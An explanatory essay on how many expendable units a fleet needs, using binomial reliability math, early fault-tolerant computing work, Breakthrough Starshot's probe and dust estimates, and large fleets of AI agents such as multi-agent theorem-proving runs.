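# How many expendable units a fleet needs, from Starshot's probes to fleets of AI agents

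## What does it mean to rely on a fleet of expendable units?

A fleet of expendable units is a group of cheap machines or programs whose operator expects some to fail and sends enough to finish the job anyway. The alternative is to rely on a single expensive machine with as much protection as its builders can afford. Most interplanetary missions have done this, sending one probe the size of a car or a piano with no spare.

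The investor Yuri Milner and the physicist Stephen Hawking announced Breakthrough Starshot in 2016. The project, now on hold, would use a laser on the ground to push hundreds or thousands of probes, each weighing a few grams, toward Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, at about a fifth of the speed of light. WVTF's *Forget Starships* explained at the time that sending so many would let the mission lose many along the way and still be useful. Breakthrough Initiatives, the organisation behind the project, estimated that each probe would cost about as much as an iPhone and gave "redundancy and coverage" as the reason for the large number.

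People who run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have begun to reason in much the same way. They start hundreds or thousands of copies at once and do not worry much about any one of them. Whether this reasoning applies to programs as well as probes depends on a few ideas from reliability engineering, most of which require no harder math than working out the odds of a dice roll.

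### Losing one unit and losing many

A unit is one member of a fleet: a probe, a satellite, or a running copy of an AI agent. It is expendable if it is cheap enough that the operator plans for some losses instead of spending whatever it takes to prevent them all. The term does not include the equipment that the units depend on. Starshot's probes were expendable, but the kilometre-wide laser they all needed was not. Breakthrough Initiatives expected the full mission to cost about as much to develop as the largest current scientific experiments, and each launch after that to cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

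Attrition is the gradual loss of units over a mission or a period of use. The loss probability, written p, is the chance that a given unit fails during the mission or task, so a p of 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance over the whole flight, not each year. Redundancy means having more units than the job needs, so that some can fail.

Suppose each of ten units has its own ten-sided die and fails if it comes up 1. The failures are then independent, meaning that knowing the third unit failed doesn't change the probability that the seventh did. On average one of the ten units fails, and usually no more than two do. The chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion.

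Suppose instead that there is one die for the entire fleet, and a 1 destroys every unit. Each unit still has a loss probability of 0.1, and the average loss is still one unit in ten, but the fleet now has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing every unit. These failures are correlated, meaning that they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. The single die represents a shared cause, which is one event or defect that makes many units fail together. Most real fleets fall between the two cases, as if each unit had its own die and one more die applied to the whole fleet.

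The probability p of losing any one unit looks the same whether units fail independently or together. An engineer who tests units one at a time, each under its own conditions, can measure p precisely and still learn nothing about whether a whole fleet would fail together.

### Three things a job can require

Whether a fleet is reliable also depends on what its operator needs from it. Some jobs need only one surviving unit. If the aim is a single close photograph of a planet, one working probe that can transmit it is enough, even if the others fail. Other jobs need a minimum number of units, as when a satellite network must keep enough satellites running to cover the ground below. In some jobs, no unit may fail. If a freight train carries ten tanks of chlorine, a leak from one is a disaster even if the other nine stay sealed.

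Engineers call all of these k-out-of-n requirements, meaning that at least k of the n units must still work. With ten units, the photograph is a 1-out-of-10 requirement and the train is 10-out-of-10. A satellite network that could lose two of its ten satellites would be 8-out-of-10.

Give each unit a loss probability of 0.1 and a die of its own. The chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that all ten fail, or 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is as near to certainty as anyone could want. The chance that none fails is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. For eight or more survivors, add up the ways of losing no more than two:

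- no failures: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- exactly one: 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387
- exactly two: 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194

The 10 and the 45 count the ways to pick which one, or which two, of the ten units fail. The sum is 0.930. So the same ten units, with the same individual quality, are almost perfectly reliable for one job, good for another, and worse than a coin toss for the third. The single shared die gives a different picture again:

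| Requirement for ten units, p = 0.1 | A separate die for each unit | One die for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| At least one works | 99.99999999% | 90% |
| At least eight work | 93% | 90% |
| None fails | 35% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the fleet behaves like a single unit, whatever the job. For an operator who bought ten units to be sure that one survives, the other nine add almost no protection. An operator who can't tolerate any failures is better off, because the failures happen together on fewer occasions, though each occasion is much worse.

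Adding units makes it more likely that enough of them survive, but also more likely that at least one fails. If units fail independently, going from ten to twelve raises the chance of at least eight survivors from 93% to 99.6%. That large gain from two cheap units is the attraction of a fleet. The same step lowers the chance of no failures from 35% to 28%, so extra units increase the risk for an operator who fears even a single failure.

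### AI agents as units

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model by itself only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it a task and a set of commands it may use. When the model writes a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text so far, and returns it all to the model for the next step. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. With the right tools, the model can edit files, run software or send email.

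Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each continuously running session of a model as one agent, which is the sensible way to count units in a fleet of agents. A thousand agents can all be sessions of the same model.

AI agents are cheap to copy because they can share one trained model, an advantage with no real counterpart in spacecraft. Training a model is very expensive, but it produces a file of numbers, and running the model means computing with that file. Chips that hold the file can serve many sessions at once, keeping a separate text for each. The thousandth agent needs a share of the chips' time and somewhere to execute its commands, but no factory or further training.

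In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can execute. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 a session. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew faster than computing power, which grew 2.6 times. Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. With a cheaper model, the chips could run around 1.9 billion, though slow data center construction could delay some of that.

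Most people run far fewer agents than a fleet. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* looked at a month of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that 84% of users ran only one or two agents at a time. But the ability to run a fleet is now an ordinary product feature. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a command that starts a team of agents, which divide up a task, work in parallel and have a verifier check the results.

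A fleet can save time because a job that splits into parts finishes sooner when the parts run side by side. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a reduction of up to 90% in the time Claude's research feature needs for complex queries. Speed may be the main benefit, since *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that extra agents do much less to increase the difficulty of the problems a model can solve. A fleet can also save money. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes trials at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, in which agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its documentation. In some runs one strong model did everything; in others it only planned, and a fast, inexpensive model did the work. Quality was similar across the mixes but costs varied enormously, which is a reason to fill a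 fleet with the cheapest models that can do the job.

Agents are also easy to replace. An operator can stop a stuck agent and start another from the same instructions, without waiting for a launch. Some developers build this turnover into their systems. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Clement Pang, describes his software Intent, which coordinates large numbers of agents. In Intent, a long-running agent can hand over to a new one before its accumulated text needs compressing. The two agents share information, and then the old one stops.

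### A thousand agents on one theorem

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a fleet of this kind in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and Anthropic had published a Lean version in September, so the project was a test of the fleet rather than the mathematics.

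One agent led 999 helpers. They had 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself, and could start from 47 smaller results that the September project had already proved. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, then submitted finished proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them. The run took 28.7 hours and used about 2 billion output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), or about 2 million per agent. In the September project, a researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days and used roughly 6 billion tokens.

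A helper in this fleet was fully expendable. Lean was the checker, meaning whatever decides which agent's result is right, and it rejects a faulty proof no matter how convincing the proof looks. A helper that spent all night on a hopeless approach therefore wasted its tokens but did no damage to the result, and another could take up the same statement. Anthropic also had each agent work in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access, and a second program screened every command and file edit before it ran. The lead was less clearly expendable, since there was only one.

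An earlier stage of the same work gives an example of a shared cause of failure. At first the agents all ran on a single machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. Martin reports that more than half of the 100-agent runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. No agent could have prevented this by being more careful, and adding a hundred more would have used up the memory sooner. Anthropic then gave each agent its own small virtual machine. This removed one thing the agents shared, but they still had others in common, including the database and the model.

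OpenAI had used a larger fleet two months before. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for some 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI's executives would say only that the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the output for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public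 prices of a weaker model, GPT-6 Astra. Over 10,000 agents, that is $1,500 each.

This was the kind of job that tolerates failure best, because one correct proof was enough, however many agents got nowhere. But the 10,000 agents' chances of success were not independent, because they exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on the problem, and good or bad ideas could spread between them.

### Two assumptions

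The case for a fleet of cheap units depends partly on losses being independent, so that each added unit brings a fresh chance of success. This is at least plausible for probes in flight, because a dust grain that destroys one does nothing to the next. But copies of a single AI model start with the same weights, so if one fails at a task, the others may well fail too.

Relying on expendable units also assumes that losing one does no harm beyond the loss itself. This is true of a dead probe, which drifts on through empty space. But an agent that goes wrong may still be running, with access to somebody's files, accounts or money, and the damage it could do has little to do with the $10 it cost to start.

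## How many units are enough when each is lost independently?

When units fail independently, the chance that several all fail is the product of their separate chances. An operator can size a fleet with little more than this rule and three numbers: the loss probability p, the number of survivors the job needs, and the acceptable risk of falling short. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* calls independence "a modeling assumption, not a physical law", and the calculations below assume it.

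### One survivor

The chance of losing two units is p × p, and the chance of losing all n is pⁿ. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − pⁿ

To find the size of the fleet, start from the largest acceptable risk of total loss and call it q. The fleet is big enough once pⁿ is no more than q. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln q / ln p

with n rounded up to a whole unit. Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. For a 99.9% chance of a survivor, q is 0.001. If p is 0.7, the ratio is −6.91 / −0.357, or 19.4, and the operator needs 20 units.

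| Loss probability p | Units for a 99.9% chance of a survivor | Units for a one-in-a-million chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 132 |

A fleet can be almost certain to keep at least one unit even if each unit usually fails. Making total loss a thousand times less likely here requires, at most, doubling the fleet. The number of units needed also doesn't depend much on knowing p, the chance of losing each unit, exactly. If an operator sends 20 units believing that p is 0.7 when it is really 0.75, the chance of losing them all rises from 0.08% to 0.3%, a difference few operators would notice.

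### A minimum number of survivors

The sum that gave a 93% chance of eight survivors out of ten works for any job that needs at least k of n units. The chance that i particular units survive and the others all fail is (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are n! / (i! (n − i)!) ways to choose the i units, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Multiplying the two, and adding up every acceptable number of survivors from k to n, gives the binomial formula:

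P(at least k survive) = Σ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = k, k + 1, …, n

With k = 1 it reduces to 1 − pⁿ.

*Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a short guide by Adams from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, applies the formula to a rescue mission that needs six working helicopters. With eight helicopters, each with a 0.2 chance of failing, the mission has a 79.7% chance of success. By the same formula, a ninth helicopter would raise that to 91% and a tenth to 97%.

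The United States had faced this problem in April 1980, when it sent eight helicopters to rescue 53 hostages in Iran and judged that it needed six. Three broke down and the commanders gave up the attempt, according to *‘Bad luck’ foiled rescue attempt*, a newspaper report on the official review. Time's *Debacle in The Desert* reports the Pentagon's explanation that more aircraft would have been easier to spot and more likely to include some that were forced down. The binomial formula holds p fixed as n grows, so it overstates the value of spares when a larger fleet puts each unit in more danger.

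The formula can also be applied in layers. In another of Adams's examples, a spacecraft has four gyroscopes and needs two of them. Each gyroscope has two sensors and needs one, and each sensor works with a probability of 0.5255. If nothing else in the gyroscope can fail, its reliability is 1 − 0.4745², or 0.775. Putting that figure into the formula for two out of four gives a system reliability of 0.962, even though each sensor is only slightly more likely to work than to fail.

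### The margin beyond the average

A fleet of k / (1 − p) units leaves k survivors on average, but it may leave fewer, so this division doesn't replace the formula even for a large fleet. If each unit has a 0.3 chance of surviving and the job needs 300 survivors, the division gives 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 units. Starshot's planners expected about 300 survivors from a thousand probes.

The number of survivors falls short of the average about half the time. If 1,000 units are each lost with probability p = 0.7, an average of 300 survive, but the chance that at least 300 survive is only 51%. That fleet is large enough for an operator who needs roughly 300 survivors, but a mission that fails with 299 has a 49% chance of failing.

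The size of the necessary margin depends on how much the number of survivors varies. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is √(np(1 − p)), which for this fleet is √210, or about 14.5. For large fleets the number of survivors closely follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average only once in a thousand times. A 99.9% chance of k survivors therefore requires

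n(1 − p) − 3.09 √(np(1 − p)) ≥ k

Solving for n gives, to a good approximation,

n ≈ [k + 3.09 √(pk) + 4.8p] / (1 − p)

The first term is k / (1 − p), from simple division, and the other two are the margin. With k = 300 and p = 0.7, the margin is (44.8 + 3.3) / 0.3, or about 160 units, so the operator should send about 1,160. Sending 1,050 would give about an 85% chance that at least 300 survive, and sending 1,100 about 98%.

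The margin grows roughly with the square root of k, so it becomes a smaller share of the fleet as the job gets bigger. At a p of 0.7:

| Survivors needed | Units that leave this many on average | Units for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 33 |
| 30 | 100 | about 155 |
| 300 | 1,000 | about 1,160 |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | about 10,500 |

A small fleet needs more than three times the average figure, and the largest one here needs only 5% extra. (For the smallest fleets the approximation is too rough, and it is better to add up the binomial terms.)

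That thin margin covers only bad luck. If the operator sends 1,160 units but the true loss probability is 0.75, the average number of survivors drops to 290, and the chance of reaching 300 falls from 99.9% to about 26%. The same error barely mattered to the operator who needed a single survivor. In a big fleet with a high minimum, luck mostly averages out, and the accuracy of p matters much more than the last few dozen units.

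### When every unit must work

At the other extreme, as with the ten tanks of chlorine, every unit must work, so k equals n and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls with every unit added. If p is 0.01, ten units all work 90% of the time and a hundred only 37%. The chance drops below one half at 69 units, and for a thousand it is about 1 in 23,000.

The same arithmetic applies to one machine that must succeed many times. Adams considers a vehicle with a 1-in-400 chance of failure per mission, restored to its original condition after each one. Its chance of completing 100 missions without failure is 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 78%.

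Designers usually know how reliable a whole system must be and need to work out how reliable to make each part. Bien (1969), in *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications*, therefore solved the formula for the reliability of each part. Bien's case was a radiator for a power plant in space, made of several hundred separate vapor chambers. A meteoroid that punctures a chamber makes it useless by letting out its vapor, but the radiator still works if enough of the others are intact. The required reliability of a chamber determines how thick its walls must be.

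Bien's tables give these figures for a system that must work 99% of the time:

| Number of parts | Reliability of each part if 80% of them must work | Reliability of each part if all must work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.2% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 87.6% | 99.990% |
| 1,000 | 82.8% | 99.999% |

If a radiator can lose a fifth of its chambers, dividing it into more chambers lets the designer use less reliable ones. If it can't lose any, having ten times as many chambers means each one's chance of failure must be ten times lower. The percentages in the first column always stay above 80%, because at 80% the average number of working chambers would only just meet the requirement.

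### Cheap units and dear ones

An operator can often choose between many unreliable units and a few reliable ones. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), a Bell Labs paper, notes that improving every block in a complex system may be uneconomical, while adding redundancy can make the system reliable even if its blocks are not. Which option is cheaper depends on what it costs to make each unit more reliable and on how many units must survive to do the job.

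Start with a job that needs one survivor. If each unit costs c, the fleet costs c times n, or about

c × |ln q| / |ln p|

where the bars mean that the minus signs are dropped. The accepted risk q is the same whichever units the operator buys, so the cheapest fleet is the one with the lowest c / |ln p|, apart from the effect of rounding up to whole units.

If the target is a one-in-a-million chance of losing every unit, an operator needs 12 units with a loss probability p of 0.3. At a cost of 1 each, they cost 12 in total. With better units, whose p is 0.01, the operator needs only three. If these cost 10 each, the total is 30, so the fleet of cheaper units costs less than half as much. If the better units cost only 2 each, three would cost 6, and the fleet of cheaper units would be twice as expensive.

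| Unit | c / \|ln p\| | Units needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1, p = 0.3 | 0.83 | 12 | 12 |
| Cost 10, p = 0.01 | 2.17 | 3 | 30 |
| Cost 2, p = 0.01 | 0.43 | 3 | 6 |

The better unit has a |ln p| about 3.8 times as large, so it replaces about 3.8 cheap units and is worth buying at up to about 3.8 times the price. (Rounding moves the break-even point to 4 in this case.) The unit cost c has to include everything that grows with the size of the fleet, such as the cost of each launch, so a gram-scale probe is not a cheap unit if its launch is expensive.

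The ranking can change when k is large. The fleet then needs about k / (1 − p) units and costs about k × c / (1 − p), so the cheaper fleet is the one with the lower c / (1 − p), the average cost per survivor. This is 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, for the cheap unit and 2 / 0.99, or 2.02, for the better unit at a price of 2, so a fleet of cheap units costs less.

To get 300 survivors with 99.9% confidence, the operator needs about 470 cheap units, at a total cost of 470, or about 310 better ones, at a total cost of 620. For a single survivor with the same confidence, the better units cost less in total, at 4 compared with 6 for the cheap ones.

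The reason is that each unit can supply at most one survivor. When the job needs only one, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.01 makes each unit 30 times less likely to be lost, so the chance of losing the whole fleet falls by a factor of 30 for every unit in it. When the job needs hundreds, the same improvement raises a unit's average contribution from 0.7 survivors to 0.99. Even a perfect unit would replace only about 1.4 units with p = 0.3, or slightly more because the fleet would need a smaller safety margin.

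### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Much of this reasoning goes back to work on computers in the 1950s. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could stay accurate when every part sometimes made mistakes. The work began as lectures at Caltech and was published in 1956. Its "organisms" are networks of simple elements that each output a yes or a no, with a small probability ε of being wrong.

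Wrong answers are a harder problem than lost probes, because a dead probe can't be mistaken for a working one, while a wrong answer looks just like a right one. One good element among many bad ones is useless without a way to identify it. Von Neumann therefore relied on majority votes, as some operators of AI agents now do.

His first method was to build three copies of a network, give them the same input, and pass their outputs to an element that goes with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. This is the binomial formula again, for two or more failures out of three. The majority element can also make a mistake, so the chance of a wrong final output is

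ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With η at 10% and ε at 1%, the vote brings the error down to 3.7%. Voting again across three copies of that whole arrangement brings it to 1.4%. Further rounds gain little, because the result can't be more reliable than the last element to handle it. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the old question of who will watch the watchman. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting pushes the output toward pure chance.

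Von Neumann proved that a version of this method can keep errors under control in a network of any size, as long as ε is below about 0.73%. But the number of elements roughly triples with each step of the calculation. For a calculation 160 steps long, he found that the network would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many elements, a factor somewhat larger than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

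His second method, multiplexing, was far less wasteful. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that carry the same message, and each element with a group of elements that works on whole bundles. In the version he calculated, a bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires are active, as no if at most 7% are, and as a malfunction otherwise. Extra stages correct bundles that have begun to drift, pushing them back toward one extreme or the other.

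With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 less than once in a billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable. He thought this much redundancy was impractical with the parts of his day, but not unreasonable for the tiny components of a nervous system.

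Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, got a stronger result from a humbler part. A relay is a switch that an electric current in a coil opens or closes. A bad one may stay open when it should close, or close when it should stay open. Moore and Shannon proved that enough relays, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable the relays are. (The coil must make some difference to whether the relay closes, since otherwise there is no signal to recover.)

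The arrangement matters because each way of connecting two relays makes one kind of failure rarer and the other more common. Suppose a relay closes 90% of the time when it should and 10% of the time when it shouldn't. Two relays in parallel, where either can carry the current, make the connection 99% of the time when they should, but also 19% of the time when they shouldn't. In series, where both must close, they make it 81% of the time when they should and 1% of the time when they shouldn't.

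Four relays can reduce both faults when wired as two parallel chains, each with two relays in series. If a relay closes with probability x, a chain conducts with probability x², and the circuit conducts with probability 1 − (1 − x²)². For the relay above, the circuit conducts 96.4% of the time when it should and 2.0% when it shouldn't. Replacing each of the four relays with a copy of the whole circuit takes 16 relays and improves these figures to 99.5% and 0.08%.

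The relay method has no separate voter, so no final element limits the reliability of the whole, though the model assumes that the wires between the relays don't fail. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues estimate in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that the relay method needs 100 to 1,000 times less redundancy than von Neumann's.

Both proofs depend on independence. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) describes the relays in Moore and Shannon's model as independent, all with the same probabilities. Von Neumann stated explicitly that his formula for the vote requires independent errors. Without independence, voting may bring no benefit. If three copies with a 10% error rate always went wrong together, the vote would be wrong 10.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy, because the majority element adds errors of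 its own.

Multiplexing also needs errors to be independent. If a wire carrying an error splits into three, all three copies carry that error, and a vote among them can't correct it. Von Neumann shuffled the wires at each restoring stage so that each element's inputs came from different places. He also conceded that it was unrealistic to assume that every element had the same fixed chance of error regardless of its inputs and history. He warned that a network with feedback could become a machine that "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them".

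## Why did Starshot plan on about a thousand probes?

Starshot planned on about a thousand probes mostly because of what they have to do at their destination. They must photograph a planet whose exact position nobody knows, then send the pictures back more than four light years with lasers whose average power is less than a thousandth of a watt. By the project's own estimates, launching three probes might be enough to get one past the dust between the stars.

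Breakthrough Initiatives' official outline said only that a mothership would carry "thousands" of probes. In *Swarming Proxima Centauri*, a study done for Starshot, Eubanks, Blase and colleagues (2023) considered hundreds to thousands. In *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*, Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 and assumed that 300 would survive.

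### The design and its status

Each probe would be a wafer-like chip, weighing about a gram, attached to a sail. The chip would carry cameras, a power supply and equipment for navigation and communication. The sail would be metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, Benford (2026) describes how a mothership would release the probes one at a time. On the ground, 100 million small lasers would combine into a single beam of about 100 gigawatts and push each sail for ten minutes.

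By then the probe would be moving at a fifth of the speed of light. It would reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest of the three stars in the Alpha Centauri system, in a little over 20 years. That star has a rocky planet, Proxima b, at a distance where liquid water might exist. The probe would have no way to stop there, and its close pass would last less than a minute, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight.

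The economics favor large numbers because extra probes would be cheap once the laser was paid for. Breakthrough Initiatives projected a few hundred thousand dollars per launch, so a thousand launches would cost a few hundred million. Benford puts the target for the whole system at about $10 billion, and even that requires laser prices to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Nobody has paid for the mission, and the project has been on hold since 2024. In 2025, Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* called Starshot "an abandoned plan" and reported that it was on indefinite hold, if not over. Benford, who led the team working on the sail, answered in March 2026 that the first phase had succeeded. That phase was meant to look for anything that would make the mission impossible, and the researchers found credible solutions to the main problems, though only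 on paper.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Scientific American also reported that the teams had found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan, and Benford agrees that the experiments have yet to be done. The accounts differ most on money. Yuri Milner pledged $100 million. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose ideas started the project, estimates that it spent about $4.5 million on contracts, while Benford estimates $25 million for the whole first phase. No Starshot probe has flown, so every loss rate for a fleet of them is a calculation or a guess.

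### The odds of a fatal hit

Interstellar dust consists of specks of rock and carbon, most of them well under a micron in size. They drift slowly, but a probe travelling at 0.2 c would hit them at 60,000 kilometres a second. *Cruise*, Breakthrough Initiatives' page on interstellar dust, estimates that each square centimetre of a probe's front would take about 1,000 hits from grains of 0.1 micron or larger during the journey. It puts the chance of hitting a 1-micron grain at 10% and the chance of hitting anything much bigger as negligible.

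The probe would fly edge-on to reduce the area that grains can hit. A chip 10 centimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres thick would have a front of 0.1 square centimetres and take about 100 of the small hits. If the 10% chance of meeting a 1-micron grain is per square centimetre, the chip's chance is about 1%, and about ten probes in a fleet of 1,000 would meet one.

It is natural to read the 10% as a chance per square centimetre, because the figure just before it, 1,000 hits, is per square centimetre, but the page gives no unit for the 10%. If it is the chance for a whole probe, about 100 of the 1,000 probes would meet such a grain. If every such hit is fatal and nothing else goes wrong, the formula for a single survivor gives the number of probes needed to reduce the chance of losing them all to one in a million. That number is three if the 10% is per square centimetre and six if it is per probe.

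These odds depend heavily on the shape of the probe and on whether it keeps its edge forward. At Starshot's rates per square centimetre:

| Probe | Area facing forward | Hits from grains of 0.1 micron or larger | Average number of 1-micron grains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m sail, 1 micron thick, edge-on and perfectly flat | 0.05 cm² | 50 | 0.005 |
| 10 cm chip, edge-on | 0.1 cm² | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 cm square chip, face-on | 100 cm² | 100,000 | 10 |
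| 4 m probe of Eubanks and colleagues, edge-on | 800 cm² | 800,000 | 80 |

The figure of 1,000 probes is based on the design in the last row. Its rim is 2 centimetres high, so even edge-on its exposed area is 8,000 times that of the small chip. Eubanks and colleagues couldn't assume it would miss the micron-sized grains, so they designed it to tolerate damage. The leading edge is a sacrificial barrier of aerogel, an extremely light solid, faced with a thin sheet of diamond. The optics have up to 169 separate elements, so the probe can lose some and still take and send pictures.

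It is unclear whether a 1-micron grain would destroy even the small chip. In *The Interaction of Relativistic Spacecrafts with the Interstellar Medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated how big a grain must be to evaporate an entire probe in one collision. The size is about 15 microns for a one-gram, needle-shaped probe 5 centimetres long and 3 millimetres thick, and about 4 microns for a smaller one measuring 1 centimetre by 1 millimetre.

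A grain's energy is proportional to its volume, so a 1-micron grain carries about 1/3,400 of the energy of a 15-micron one. By the same calculation, it would evaporate roughly 0.13 cubic millimetres, leaving a pit about half a millimetre across surrounded by melted material. A pit that size would do little harm to the shield, but in the wrong part of the electronics it could end the mission. Lubin's *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016) also raised the question of how much damage such a hit would do, and noted that no accelerator can fire dust at these speeds to test it. Ten in a thousand is therefore the number of probes hit, and some of those might keep working.

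Grains large enough to be certain to destroy a probe are much rarer, though estimates of how rare vary enormously. Using a standard model of interstellar dust, Hoang and colleagues put the chance of hitting a 15-micron grain during the whole trip at about 10⁻⁵⁰. The number is so small mainly because the model's formula drops off steeply for grains above a quarter of a micron. Spacecraft and radar have detected more big grains near the Sun than the formula predicts.

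A different model, which fits measurements made inside the solar system, gives the one-gram probe about a 1% chance of meeting a grain of 5 microns or more. Such a grain could destroy the smaller needle, but that needle has a ninth of the frontal area, so its chance of meeting one is nearer 0.1%, or one probe in a thousand. Hoang and colleagues expect the true figure to be lower, because the model describes dust in the plane of the planets and the route to Alpha Centauri leaves that plane.

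Long (2023), in *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles*, is much less reassuring. Long uses the total mass of dust along the route to calculate how many hits there would be if all the grains were one size. Grains about a micron across would produce 5,200 hits per square centimetre, and grains about eight times wider would produce ten. These are upper limits, because real dust is a mixture of sizes and most of it is finer, but Starshot's figure for 1-micron grains is far lower, at one hit for every ten square centimetres.

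Starshot's dust counts look low. At Long's density, each square centimetre of the probe's front sweeps up about a hundred-millionth of a gram of dust during the trip. A thousand grains, mostly near 0.1 micron as in any ordinary mix of sizes, add up to less than 1% of that. Hoang and colleagues assume about as much dust as Long does. The 1% chance of a hit is therefore best treated as optimistic, and it could be wrong by a large factor.

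A fleet that needs only one survivor could tolerate even a large error in this figure. Probes a few thousand kilometres apart hit different dust grains, so these losses should be independent. John Forbes and Avi Loeb of Harvard relied on this independence when they answered a reader on the project's behalf about the interplanetary dust section of Breakthrough Initiatives' *Cruise*. They judged the risk from dust "quite manageable" but advised sending several craft, so that others would finish the journey if one hit a particularly large grain.

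A single large ship has no such protection. *Reply to 'A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"'* (2010) considers one with a front 10 metres square, which would hit about 400 grains of 100 microns in 3.26 light years. If one such collision would destroy a ship that costs several hundred billion euros, the probability of a collision needs to be extremely close to zero. A large ship can carry heavy shielding or a way to deflect dust, but the only realistic defense for probes of a few grams is to make them narrow and send many, according to *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017).

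### Wear that reaches every probe

Each small grain that hits a probe blasts out a tiny crater, and over 20 years the craters overlap and wear away the surface. Hoang and colleagues calculate that a probe at 0.2 c would lose about 0.5 millimetres from its front if the route contains as little material as astronomers' measurements allow. There could be up to three times as much material, which would cause up to three times as much erosion. Heat would also melt the probe's surface to a greater depth, about 3 millimetres in quartz and 1 millimetre in graphite.

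Hoang and colleagues recommend a graphite shield 1 to 3 millimetres thick. Long finds a similar range, 1.4 to 3 millimetres, for several light materials. Such a shield weighs little on a narrow probe, since each half millimetre of graphite over a front of 0.1 square centimetres adds about a hundredth of a gram.

Erosion depends much less on chance than the rare large hit does. Long's figure for typical grains implies about 3,500 hits on a front of 0.1 square centimetres, and that number would vary between probes by around √3,500, or 59, which is less than 2%. Probes that fly the same route with the same shield therefore wear down at nearly the same rate. If the shield is 1 millimetre thick and the journey erodes 1.5 millimetres, practically all of them lose it before they arrive, and sending ten thousand instead of one thousand makes no difference. If the designers are 95% sure that the shield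 is thick enough, a fleet of any size has a 5% chance of total loss.

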